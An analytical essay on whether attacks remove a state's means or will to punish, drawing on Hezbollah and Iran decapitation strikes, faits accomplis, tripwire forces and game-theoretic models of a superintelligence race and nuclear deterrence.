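No state has suffered a nuclear decapitation strike, so the only recent evidence comes from conventional wars. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran, is the clearest case of a strike weakening a threat. Estimates before the war commonly put its arsenal at around 150,000 rockets and missiles. In June 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, threatened to fight Israel without rules or limits and said no place in the country would be safe. Earlier that year, researchers at Israel's Reichman University had forecast 2,500 to 3,000 rockets and missiles a day in a full-scale war.

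Israel had hidden explosives in thousands of Hezbollah's pagers, and on September 17 they exploded in the hands and pockets of its members. Hand-held radios blew up the next day. Over the following ten days Israel killed commanders of Hezbollah's elite force, bombed well over a thousand targets in a single day, many of them weapons stores, and then killed Nasrallah in his headquarters. Within two weeks it had attacked Hezbollah's leaders, its weapons, and the communications between its leaders and fighters.

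Hezbollah kept fighting for another two months, but its rate of fire was far below the forecast. On November 24, one of its heaviest days, it fired about 250 projectiles, roughly a tenth of what the Israeli researchers had expected. Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, estimated in late October that about 20 percent of Hezbollah's rockets and missiles remained. He was describing his own side's success, so his figure may be too low.

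Lost capacity only partly explains Hezbollah's restraint. Hezbollah had been exchanging fire with Israel since October 2023 but had kept most of its long-range missiles out of the fight even while its arsenal was intact. It had reasons to hold back, including the destruction that an all-out war would bring to Lebanon. By the time Israel had made restraint pointless, many of the missiles and the people who knew how to use them were gone. If a threatener waits for a clear trigger, its enemy may disarm it in steps before that trigger comes.

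After the ceasefire of November 2024, it is harder to tell whether Hezbollah lacked the capacity to punish Israel or the will. Israel continued to strike targets in Lebanon, and Hezbollah stayed out of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. But in early March 2026, after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, it reportedly fired rockets into Israel again. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) noted that this would be its first rocket attack on Israel since the ceasefire. Hezbollah almost certainly already had some of those rockets before then, so its earlier restraint must have been partly a choice. That choice hurt Iran, which had armed Hezbollah partly to deter Israel from attacking Iran. Iran had lost part of its own capacity to punish in Lebanon months before the June 2025 war.

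### Iran in June 2025

Israel opened its twelve-day war with Iran on June 13, 2025 by attacking nuclear sites and missile bases and killing the head of the Revolutionary Guard, the chief of the general staff and the commander of the missile force. Two members of the Guard told the New York Times that Iran had planned to reply with up to 1,000 ballistic missiles. The strikes on the bases kept crews from moving that many to launchers, and the first waves contained about 100. The killings probably also contributed to the smaller response. The Institute for the Study of War attributes a delay in Iran's first retaliation to disrupted command.

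Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles over the twelve days. According to Israeli military figures reported in The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* (2025), Iran began with about 2,500 missiles and still had 1,000 to 1,500 at the end. But Israel had destroyed about 250 launchers, two-thirds of the total, which left only around 100. Missiles are no use for retaliation without launchers, as Wohlstetter's list of hurdles would suggest.

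Iran evidently limited its reply to the United States because it did not want a larger war, not because it lacked the means. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had warned the Americans that joining the war would bring them irreparable damage. After they bombed its nuclear sites, Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar and gave notice beforehand. It had many more missiles that could reach Qatar.

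### Iran in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, and on the first day they killed Khamenei, the new head of the Guard, and the new chief of the general staff. The Guard announced that it was about to launch the "most devastating operation" in the Islamic Republic's history.

Iran's fire at Israel then fell. The Institute for the Study of War counted at least 20 barrages on February 28 but only four in the 24 hours to the following afternoon, US Eastern Time. The barrages were small and poorly coordinated, and some personnel had reportedly stopped going to their bases for fear of being bombed. This pattern suggests that the bombing weakened Iran's ability to fight, though its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, claimed in The National (2026) that bombing the capital had "no impact on our ability to conduct war".

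Yet Iran's retaliation was very large overall. JINSA's *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (2026), from a Washington institute that favours close American military ties with Israel, put the total by early April at about 2,181 ballistic missiles, 5,156 drones and 59 cruise missiles. That is about four times as many ballistic missiles as Iran fired in June 2025, and more than Israel thought it had left after that war. Iran had therefore either rebuilt quickly or had more missiles than Israel knew.

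Much of this fire went to the Gulf states that host American bases. By March 1, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain together had reported intercepting 307 ballistic missiles and 969 drones. As in Israel, the rate soon fell. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles on the first day and engaged ten on March 17, but it found no apparent reduction in the rate after the third day. The attackers had quickly destroyed Iran's ability to fire in mass, but for weeks they failed to stop the remaining launches.

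Iran could continue because it had prepared to lose its leaders. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* describes how the Guard reorganised around 2009. Each of Iran's 31 provinces has its own headquarters and chain of command, and the provincial commander can make decisions if contact with Tehran is lost. Araghchi said the units were working from general instructions issued in advance, which is the approach Eisenhower took, but with conventional weapons.

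It had the drawbacks Wohlstetter would have expected. Iranian drones struck Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes Araghchi as saying, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." After a ceasefire took effect on April 8, Iran fired another 155 missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states. JINSA thinks Tehran may have been unable to stop some of the launches immediately, though it may also have wanted some fire to continue for the sake of the negotiations. A few stray drones did not restart the war, but a provincial commander who missed the news of a ceasefire would be far more dangerous if he had nuclear weapons.

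The attackers repeatedly overestimated what they had achieved. According to Armstrong (2026), a Canadian specialist in operations research, they claimed in the first week to have destroyed 75 percent of Iran's missile launchers, and in the second to have cut its missile fire by 90 percent. On March 5, JINSA published *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*. Israeli assessments after the ceasefire still put launcher losses at 70 to 75 percent, but that figure included launchers that were only temporarily out of action, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Achievements in Operation Roaring Lion* (2026). The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026) reported in late April that Iran still had much of its missile arsenal.

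Launch counts also understate the harm Iran could do. Kelly Grieco, an American analyst quoted by DW, found that fewer than 5 percent of Iran's missiles and drones hit anything in the opening days, but that the share rose after launches fell by more than 90 percent. Iran also changed its targets. Armstrong notes that less than a tenth of its missiles and drones were aimed at Israel, while it continued to damage refineries and keep tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Frightening a tanker captain takes much less than the coordinated salvo of hundreds of missiles needed to overwhelm Israel's air defences.

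Killing the leaders doesn't seem to have reduced Iran's will to fight. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the country might be weaker economically, industrially and in some of its strategic capabilities, but that Israel now faced a "bolder, self-confident Iran". Older Guard officers had taken over, including Ahmad Vahidi, who was confirmed as the force's commander in August, according to Fortune (2026). The attackers had also killed the supreme leader and said they wanted to topple the regime, which gave Iran's rulers less reason for restraint than in June 2025. With so little left to protect, those rulers may have become more willing to punish despite being weaker.

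The later exchanges were smaller. In June, after American strikes on its south, Iran claimed to have hit 21 American military targets. *Iran's Revolutionary Guard says 21 US military targets hit across region* (Chouiref and Dincel, 2026) also reports that Jordan shot down all five missiles it detected heading for one of the bases. In July the Americans bombed Iran for two weeks and resumed a naval blockade. At the end of August, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Jordan in retaliation for an American strike on an island in the strait. Jordan said it intercepted eight, and an American source quoted in Ynet's *Iran fires ballistic missiles at US bases in Jordan* reported no significant impact. By November the ceasefire had broken down, and on November 27 the commander of Iran's missile force promised to break the blockade, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran's Guards aerospace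 commander says enemy should expect action* (2026).

### When a threat outlives the blow

Hezbollah and Iran both lost most of their leaders and many of their weapons. Both began by firing about a tenth of what they had planned or their enemies had expected, judging Iran by its first waves in June 2025. Iran recovered better in 2026. It is a large country with buried missile bases and 31 provincial commands, and it had seen the previous summer how Israel would attack. Hezbollah had a small territory, and Israel had infiltrated its communications and supply chain. In both cases the survivors could still fire, so decapitation mainly removed the capacity to punish on a large scale in the first few days.

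How much losing weapons matters depends on the punishment threatened. Hezbollah had threatened to overwhelm Israel, and a tenth of the expected fire could not do that. Iran's threat to shipping needed only a few working launchers and someone willing to use them, so it survived the loss of most of the arsenal. In the model, s for Iran was well above the share of its weapons that survived.

The victim of a nuclear attack might not have time to recover as Iran did. Iran replaced its commanders over days and months while the war went on, and its crews could repair disabled launchers. A state hit by a hundred nuclear warheads might have to rely on the officers, orders and radios it still had in the first hour. This is why the nuclear states prepared their delegations, letters and command rockets in advance.

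A state can keep its ability to retaliate and still fail to deter an attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026 after seeing it retaliate in June 2025, and the United States struck again in June, July and August. They evidently thought they could bear the retaliation, or expected to suppress more of it than they did. A former deputy head of the American command for the Middle East later called the failure to destroy Iran's missiles and drones the "most significant failure" of the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former CENTCOM deputy cmdr. discusses significant US-Israeli Iran war failures*.

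There is one sign that Iran's surviving missiles and drones may have restrained the United States. National Herald's *Iran strikes US bases in Jordan after deadly attack on Larak Island* reports that after a wave of American strikes on July 29, President Trump suspended further attacks following appeals from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All three were within range of those weapons, and fear of more Iranian fire may have prompted their appeals. The pause lasted only a month.

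## Losing the will to punish: the fait accompli

A state can keep all its missiles and commanders and still decide not to punish a rival, because the rival may already have what it wanted and taking it back may mean starting a war. Governments have often exploited this reluctance by quickly seizing a piece of territory and then stopping.

Scholars call such a move a fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact". It is a limited gain, made quickly or by surprise, that the other side must either accept or escalate to reverse. Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, complained that scholars had studied it so little that even its definition was not widely known. The American political scientist Dan Altman, whose 2017 article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* gave it a central place, defined it as a gain that a state hopes to get away with because its adversary would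 rather give way than escalate.

### Seizing land without defeating an army

A state that wants a neighbour's border valley could threaten war unless the neighbour hands it over. This is coercion, and the neighbour decides while it still holds the valley. The state could instead start an all-out war and destroy the neighbour's army, after which the neighbour's decisions would hardly matter. In a fait accompli, the state occupies the valley overnight and leaves the rest of the neighbour's army alone. The neighbour could still counterattack, but the occupier is betting that it won't.

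An invasion can be an outright conquest for its victim and a fait accompli for other states. When Iraq overran Kuwait in August 1990, Kuwait's army had little left to fight with. The United States and its allies had lost nothing and had to decide whether to drive the Iraqis out.

In slides for the research firm NSI (2018), Altman warned that a state with a credible threat against outright conquest may not have one against faits accomplis. People may well doubt that a government will fight for an uninhabited reef, though few would doubt that it will fight for its capital.

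A fait accompli need not involve land or soldiers. War on the Rocks cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which President Nasser carried out without making a threat first. Britain and France, together with Israel, invaded Egypt to reverse it. They were winning the fighting when American financial and diplomatic pressure made them stop. Even a state with enough troops to reverse a fait accompli may therefore find the consequences of doing so too severe.

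### Salami tactics

A state can also take what it wants in steps that are each too small to be worth a war, an approach known as salami tactics. Schelling illustrated it with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades about, then goes a little deeper, and his parents can never point to a moment when he clearly disobeyed.

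Suppose the defender would lose 15 in a war, and the challenger takes slices worth 5 each. No single slice is worth fighting for, but after twenty of them the defender has lost 100. If it had known that nineteen more would follow, it should have fought over the first. But it can't know this, and the challenger has an incentive to claim that each slice is the last.

In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that treaties required Germany to keep free of soldiers. France had the larger army but did not use it. The step looked small because the land was already German. But Germany later fortified its western border, which made it harder for France to attack when Hitler moved against Czechoslovakia and Poland.

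Altman's doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), examines how threats fail against faits accomplis. It treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for gains it can simply take and an adversary trying to block them with red lines. Red lines are most vulnerable to a fait accompli when they are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. For example, a promise to defend the mainland leaves out the islands offshore, and a promise to answer an invasion is hard to keep if the invaders wear no insignia. Gradual progress in AI makes it similarly hard to draw a red line.

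### Who has to start the war

A seizure of territory shifts the decision about whether to risk a war from the attacker to the defender. The occupier only has to stay where it is, like the driver of Schelling's parked car, while the defender, having failed to deter the entry, must now compel a withdrawal.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) describes the pressure a fait accompli puts on the defender. If only fighting can undo the change, the defender knows that fighting would do it more harm than giving way and that it would be the one starting the war. The article quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that the former defender is "now the potential challenger". Its allies and voters may then blame it for the war.

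In the earlier model's terms, nearly all of the defender's capacity to punish survives (s stays close to 1), but the defender becomes less likely to use it (r falls). It shouldn't take much punishment to protect a small prize. If a reef is worth 5 to the rival and it would lose 300 under full punishment, a chance of punishment just under 2 percent would be enough to deter it, even if the seizure were certain to succeed and involved no other losses. But if full punishment means a major war over a reef, the rival may doubt that the chance is even 2 percent.

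### Tarar's question

*A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), by the political scientist Ahmer Tarar, formally models a state's choice between seizing land and demanding it. In a fait accompli, one state takes something by force, and the other then either acquiesces or goes to war to reverse it. The following example, in the style of Fearon's bargaining theory, uses invented numbers to show what each state stands to gain or lose.

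Suppose two states each value a disputed territory at 100, and the defender holds all of it. In a war, the defender would win the whole territory with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. War is therefore worth 60 − 15 = 45 to the defender and 40 − 15 = 25 to the challenger.

If the challenger makes a threat, the defender can work out that war is worth only 25 to the challenger. An offer of slightly more than 25 makes peace better for the challenger, and any threat to fight for more is a bluff. If the challenger seizes land instead, the defender compares what it has left with the 45 that war is worth to it. The challenger can take up to 55 before the defender does better by fighting. Seizing land therefore gets the challenger more than twice as much as threatening, although its army is no stronger. The difference of 30 is the combined cost of war to both sides.

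The seizure may also make a later war harder for the defender to win. If the challenger captures a mountain range, and holding it cuts the defender's chance of winning to 0.5, war is worth only 35 to the defender and the challenger can keep up to 65. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, think this is a common motive. An attacker that captures an island or a ridge can fortify it, or use its resources to pay for more weapons, and democracies are especially reluctant to enter wars they are unlikely to win.

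This doesn't yet explain why the states fail to make a deal. Suppose the challenger loses 5 in troops and sanctions by seizing the land, and ends up with 50 while the defender keeps 45. A deal that gave the challenger 52 and the defender 48 would leave both better off. According to War on the Rocks, Tarar attributes the fait accompli to a commitment problem. A defender could, for instance, promise to hand over the land next year and spend the year fortifying it. A challenger that expects this will prefer to take the land now.

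Seizures can also go wrong when the challenger overestimates the damage war would do to the defender. If that damage is only 3, not the 15 the challenger assumed, war is worth 57 to the defender. The defender will then fight rather than accept a seizure that leaves it with 45, and the challenger will end up in a war it meant to avoid.

### How often states have done it

According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Altman counted 112 land grabs that seized territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that made another state cede territory. He defines a land grab as a military deployment that takes a disputed piece of territory with the aim of keeping it.

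The count of successful threats probably misses some cases, because a government that gives up land after a private warning may never admit it. The gap between successful threats and seizures is wide enough that it would remain after some undercounting. The two counts also measure slightly different things, because a seizure may not last. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and lost them within three months.

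Altman has since extended the data. His book *Taking Territory* (2026) draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the publisher's description at Sanctum Books. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports his finding that before 1945, states that attempted conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, but now they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war.

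States that seize territory in a fait accompli don't always avoid a military response. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. India fought for about two months to recover the heights, and hundreds of soldiers died on each side.

The land seized is often worth little, and Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that its material or ethnic value largely fails to explain the seizures since 1945. They suggest that actors often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and they trace many attempts to officers pursuing their own careers. If they are right, a threat to punish the state may have little effect on the person who makes the decision, because an officer can win a promotion for the seizure while the sanctions fall on others.

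### Two seizures undone and one that lasted

On April 2, 1982, Argentina invaded the Falklands, a British territory in the South Atlantic with about 1,800 inhabitants. The military government expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. Britain instead sent a fleet some 8,000 miles and recaptured the islands by June 14. In the war, 255 British and 649 Argentine service members died.

Iraq's occupation of Kuwait lasted about seven months. The United Nations imposed sanctions within days, and the United States assembled a coalition with more than half a million American troops. The coalition began bombing on January 17, 1991, and expelled the Iraqi army at the end of February in a ground war that lasted about a hundred hours.

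Russia took Crimea from Ukraine almost without bloodshed. In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament and then surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia annexed the peninsula on March 18. Ukraine withdrew its remaining troops, and Western governments imposed sanctions but did not send forces. After Russia's full invasion in 2022, Ukrainian attacks drove much of the Russian Black Sea Fleet out of its main Crimean port but did not end the occupation.

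| | Falklands, 1982 | Kuwait, 1990–91 | Crimea, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the most to lose | Britain | Kuwait | Ukraine |
| Its own ability to reverse the seizure | Sufficient, but only just | Almost none | Very weak |
| Outside help | Supplies and intelligence | A large coalition | Sanctions, but no troops |
| Did the occupier have nuclear weapons? | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Reversed in ten weeks | Reversed in seven months | Not reversed |

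The value of the territory doesn't explain the difference. According to The National Interest's *South China Sea*, whether a state tries to retake land at once or waits depends on how valuable the land is and how visible the seizure was. The article cites Crimea, with its naval base at Sevastopol, as strategically valuable. Yet Ukraine did not fight for Crimea in 2014, while Britain fought for islands that were little known to its citizens. Britain's stake was mostly its reputation and its duty to the islanders.

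The losses expected from reversing each seizure distinguish the cases better. Argentina could sink British ships, but it couldn't threaten Britain itself. Iraq had a large army, and many Americans feared thousands of deaths, but 148 died in combat. Anyone who fought Russia over Crimea would have faced a nuclear power on its own border. Ukraine's acting defence minister told his colleagues that only about 5,000 troops in the whole country were ready for action, while tens of thousands of Russian soldiers stood near the frontier.

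Russia's seizure of Crimea is only partly an example of lost will. Ukraine had the strongest reason to fight but very little to fight with. The United States had the forces, but it had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine and did not want to risk nuclear war. Kuwait was as helpless against Iraq as Ukraine was against Russia, but outsiders rescued it because they cared about Gulf oil and could act without much fear for their own cities.

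An occupier's nuclear weapons don't always deter the other side from fighting to retake territory. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the year before the Kargil war, and India fought anyway, though it kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control to limit the danger of escalation. India also had much stronger conventional forces than Pakistan.

Chance also played a part. In early 1982 Britain was planning to sell one of its aircraft carriers to Australia and to scrap other ships. Argentina's junta seems to have misjudged Britain's will to fight, but if it had invaded a year or two later, Britain might not have had the fleet to retake the islands.

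### Soldiers as a tripwire

If seizures succeed because the defender would have to start the shooting, one remedy is to make the attacker start it. A tripwire force is a body of troops too small to stop an attack or slow it much, stationed where the attacker can't avoid them. Schelling's example was the allied garrison of about 12,000 soldiers in West Berlin, a Western enclave in communist East Germany. He asked what so few could do against the Red Army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would leave the United States with no graceful way to stay out of the war.

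An attacker may be able to seize territory without killing the troops stationed there as a tripwire. Fewer than a hundred British marines and sailors guarded the Falklands' capital, and the Argentine landing force had orders to avoid killing them. It captured them and sent them home. Their presence had not deterred the landing, but Britain went to war even though they had not been killed. In Crimea, too, the Russians mostly surrounded Ukrainian soldiers and waited for them to give up.

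The theory also assumes that voters will demand a war when their soldiers die. Reiter and Poast list occasions when Americans did not demand one. After peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew. By late October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers had killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

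The political scientists Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave tested part of the idea in an online experiment, described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). They showed 1,200 people five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and varied 15 details at random. People were about three percentage points more likely to support intervention if American troops were stationed in the victim's country, whether there were a few thousand or tens of thousands. An alliance treaty added about five points.

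The war's likely outcome and casualties mattered far more. Support was about 15 points lower when the intervention would probably fail than when it was almost certain to succeed. It was about 17 points lower when more than 10,000 American casualties were likely than when several hundred were. A seizure that leaves the occupier dug in makes both failure and heavy casualties more likely, so it may reduce public support by more than a garrison adds.

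None of the troops in these scenarios had come under attack. Musgrave and Ward tested the effect of such attacks in further experiments, in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on American troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and people seemed to want revenge more than they worried about the country's reputation. In the published version, *The tripwire effect* (2023), they concluded that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

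Other surveys give the theory a little more support. Reiter and Poast cite an experiment by Michael Tomz in which a president threatened an invader and then did nothing. People disapproved more strongly if 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar reaction among British people who read about the deaths of four pilots. But these experiments measured anger at a leader who had broken his word, and people might not be angry at a leader who had promised nothing.

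Public support for defending allies may also be high before anyone dies. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Support Using US Troops to Defend Poland* (2025) reports that 82 percent of Americans would support using US troops if an ally were invaded. A smaller majority supported it when the question described a particular invasion. These levels leave limited room for soldiers' deaths to raise support. But people answering a survey haven't seen soldiers' coffins on television, and a president's decision may depend more on his generals and advisers than on a shift of a few points in the polls.

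### Arriving too late

Reiter and Poast raise another objection, which holds even if soldiers' deaths guarantee a war. An attacker may attack even though it believes the defender will come, because it expects to finish before the defender arrives.

Their main evidence is from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over in days. Stalin said the Americans "should not have time to come to their senses".

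Stalin was wrong about the timing. American troops arrived within days of the June invasion and, with their allies, eventually drove the North Koreans back. The United States was willing to respond, but this had not deterred Stalin because he expected to win before a response could make a difference.

Stalin probably had other reasons for changing his mind besides the withdrawal of American troops. Between his two decisions, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the communists won the civil war in China. In a speech in January 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, appeared to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen", and that Stalin kept worrying about American intervention. They claim only that the withdrawal helped make him confident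 of a quick victory.

Reiter and Poast draw the same lesson from the German attack on Belgium in 1914. The German chief of staff, Moltke, already assumed that Britain would join the war, so the deaths of a few British soldiers would not have changed his expectations. He needed speed. The Belgians estimated that they needed 60,000 men to hold the fortress city of Liège, but they had 25,000 there when the Germans came. Reiter and Poast think a substantial British force in Belgium before the crisis might have prevented the war. This is more speculative than the Korean case, since Belgium was neutral and Britain never sent such a force.

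West Berlin remains the best-known apparent success of a tripwire. According to Reiter and Poast, archives opened since the Cold War show no Soviet plan to invade it, even as a contingency, so there was no attack for the garrison to deter. Their inference is reasonable, but the archives could also lack a plan because the garrison had deterred Soviet leaders from considering an invasion. In his slides for NSI, Altman still described tripwires as often the best tool against faits accomplis and cited Berlin as a precedent. He added that placing one can provoke a rival, and that an American tripwire may not be worth its risks and costs.

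Reiter and Poast prefer forces large enough to defeat the attack or delay it until help comes. This approach, called deterrence by denial, leaves the defender with less need to prove its will afterwards. They applied the argument to the Baltic states, where NATO agreed in 2016 to station battle groups of about 1,200 soldiers each. In a RAND Corporation war game that year, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. NATO has since strengthened its forces in the region, and in 2025 Germany activated a full brigade for Lithuania.

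Larger forces cost more, and they may embolden the ally they protect. They also don't help if they are in the wrong place. British troops stationed in Belgium before 1940 would probably not have been in the Ardennes, where the main German attack came.

### Waiting for a better moment

A defender that loses a valley or an island to a fait accompli usually keeps the rest of its army, its economy and its government. These cases are useful for studying the loss of will, because the defender often could punish the seizure but chooses not to. They are a poor guide to attacks that destroy weapons and command, because a defender that has lost only the will to punish can still change its mind.

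The losing side may also grow stronger. Armenian forces took Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts from Azerbaijan in the early 1990s. Azerbaijan accepted a ceasefire in 1994, spent much of its later oil income on weapons, and recovered most of the land in a six-week war in 2020 and the rest in 2023. This was possible because Azerbaijan had kept its independence, its oil fields and the freedom to rearm after the first defeat.

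## Whether a successful superintelligence bid would remove the means to punish

A state that loses a race for superintelligence may never get the chance to rearm and try again, as Azerbaijan did. The argument that success cancels the threat applies to AI only if the winner's success destroys most of its rivals' means to punish it, or their readiness to use them. Whether it would is an empirical question that remains open because nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

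### Four meanings of success

A "successful bid" may mean that a laboratory has trained a capable system and seen it pass its tests. It may mean that the owner has deployed the system, with many copies working on weapons design, hacking or further AI research, or that this work has produced new weapons or economic power. Or it may mean that the owner holds a decisive strategic advantage, which must also last indefinitely under the definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026).

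Building a superintelligence doesn't by itself remove other states' means to punish its owner. On the day the system passes its tests, they have all the missiles, markets and allies they had the day before, and they probably still have nearly all of them when deployment starts. They begin to lose these means when the system's work starts to give its owner an advantage in a war or trade dispute. Once the owner can get its way against any opposition, they have by definition lost almost all of them. So a state that threatens to punish a rival for possessing superintelligence may still be at full strength when it has to act, but if it waits until the rival is dominant, its threat is empty.

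The gaps between these moments depend on what the system is making. A cyberweapon is software, so a system able to design one might have it working within days, whereas a missile defence needs radars, interceptors and factories to build them.

Rivals may also fail to notice that the first gap has opened. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, so much could happen without outsiders seeing it. If other governments learn of a system only from the weapons it has designed, they will have missed the period when they could have punished its owner at full strength.

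### The case that the means would go

Hendrycks and colleagues name several inventions that could each disable part of a nuclear deterrent. New sensors might make the ocean "transparent" and reveal missile submarines. AI might pinpoint mobile launchers on land, and a good enough missile defence could stop the remaining missiles. A machine for generating elaborate deceptions might leave a government unsure what was happening to it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds autonomous weapons that could knock out command systems very quickly.

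These inventions could work together even if none were perfect. An attacker that destroyed 90 percent of a rival's warheads and shot down 90 percent of the rest would let through one in a hundred. If the rival started with 1,000, ten would still get through, and those could devastate one or two large cities.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, put less weight on any particular weapon than on how quickly the owner of a superintelligence could develop and field new ones. A rival can adapt to one new kind of drone, but superhuman engineers might produce the next weapon before the rival finished adapting. Nuclear forces change slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), formal construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late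 in the century. If AI found a weakness in the design, the navy might need a decade to correct it, and AI might find more weaknesses in the meantime.

The usual explanation of how one state could get so far ahead is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system running at once, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI progress would take a year.

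Two critics of their proposals, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead in AI, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the first to fully automate its research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as finding it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and as expecting the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents.

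These are all things a superintelligence might invent, and many of them can't be tested beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" in their list. Such surprises are possible, but a government can't use them to estimate how much of its arsenal would survive.

### What Tan's model takes for granted

Tan reaches a firmer conclusion with a formal model, but he assumes the part that matters here. In his race, the first state to deploy becomes the leader and the other becomes the follower. Let π be the chance that the system does what its makers intend, V the value of the prize, I the cost of the project, and S the follower's share of the prize. If the system goes wrong, both sides suffer D. Their payoffs are then

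Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger. The disaster term cancels out, as before. If the follower gets nothing (S = 0), leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

Neither payoff includes any punishment for the leader. Tan's assumption that the winner will dominate the loser enters only through S, which he sets near zero. But S describes who gets the benefits of AI, and a state could get none of them and still have working missiles.

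Suppose instead that a leader who succeeds can expect punishment worth P. Its payoff falls by πP, and with S = 0 it now prefers to lead only if

V > I/π + P.

The earlier model has a prize of 100, a cost of 10 and an even chance of success. Without punishment, any prize above 20 is worth racing for. P must reach 80, or about 27 percent of a full punishment of 300, before a prize of 100 is no longer worth it. This is the same threshold as before, so the race doesn't by itself make punishment useless. Tan's treatment of legal liability shows the same effect. When he adds a cost that only the leader bears if its system goes wrong, that cost doesn't cancel out, and the leader needs a larger prize before it will deploy.

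A race can still make a state harder to deter. Tan assigns the follower a payoff of zero if a rival's system succeeds, but a state that expects to lose its independence would count that as a heavy loss. If it values the loss at 50, the punishment needed to stop it from racing rises from 80 to 130, or 43 percent of the full 300. However, if losers keep enough weapons to punish the winner severely, losing is less likely to cost them their independence, so they have less reason to race.

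### Why nuclear retaliation might survive

Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear deterrence would outlast even superintelligence. To escape retaliation, the winner of the race would need either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he considers both unlikely.

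A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, without a rehearsal under real conditions. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

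The assumption that launchers fail independently favours the defender, because a single flaw in the command network might disable every launcher at once. Fearon replies that a cyberattack on command would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombing or the overthrow of the government. Like Delaney, he counts on states to isolate their command networks.

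A perfect defence looks even harder to build. The other side could send missiles on unpredictable paths and surround them with decoys, or avoid missiles altogether. American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the nuclear powers could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Fearon also mentions that a desperate state could smuggle nuclear devices into its rival's cities, which might preserve deterrence but would carry a frightening risk of accidents.

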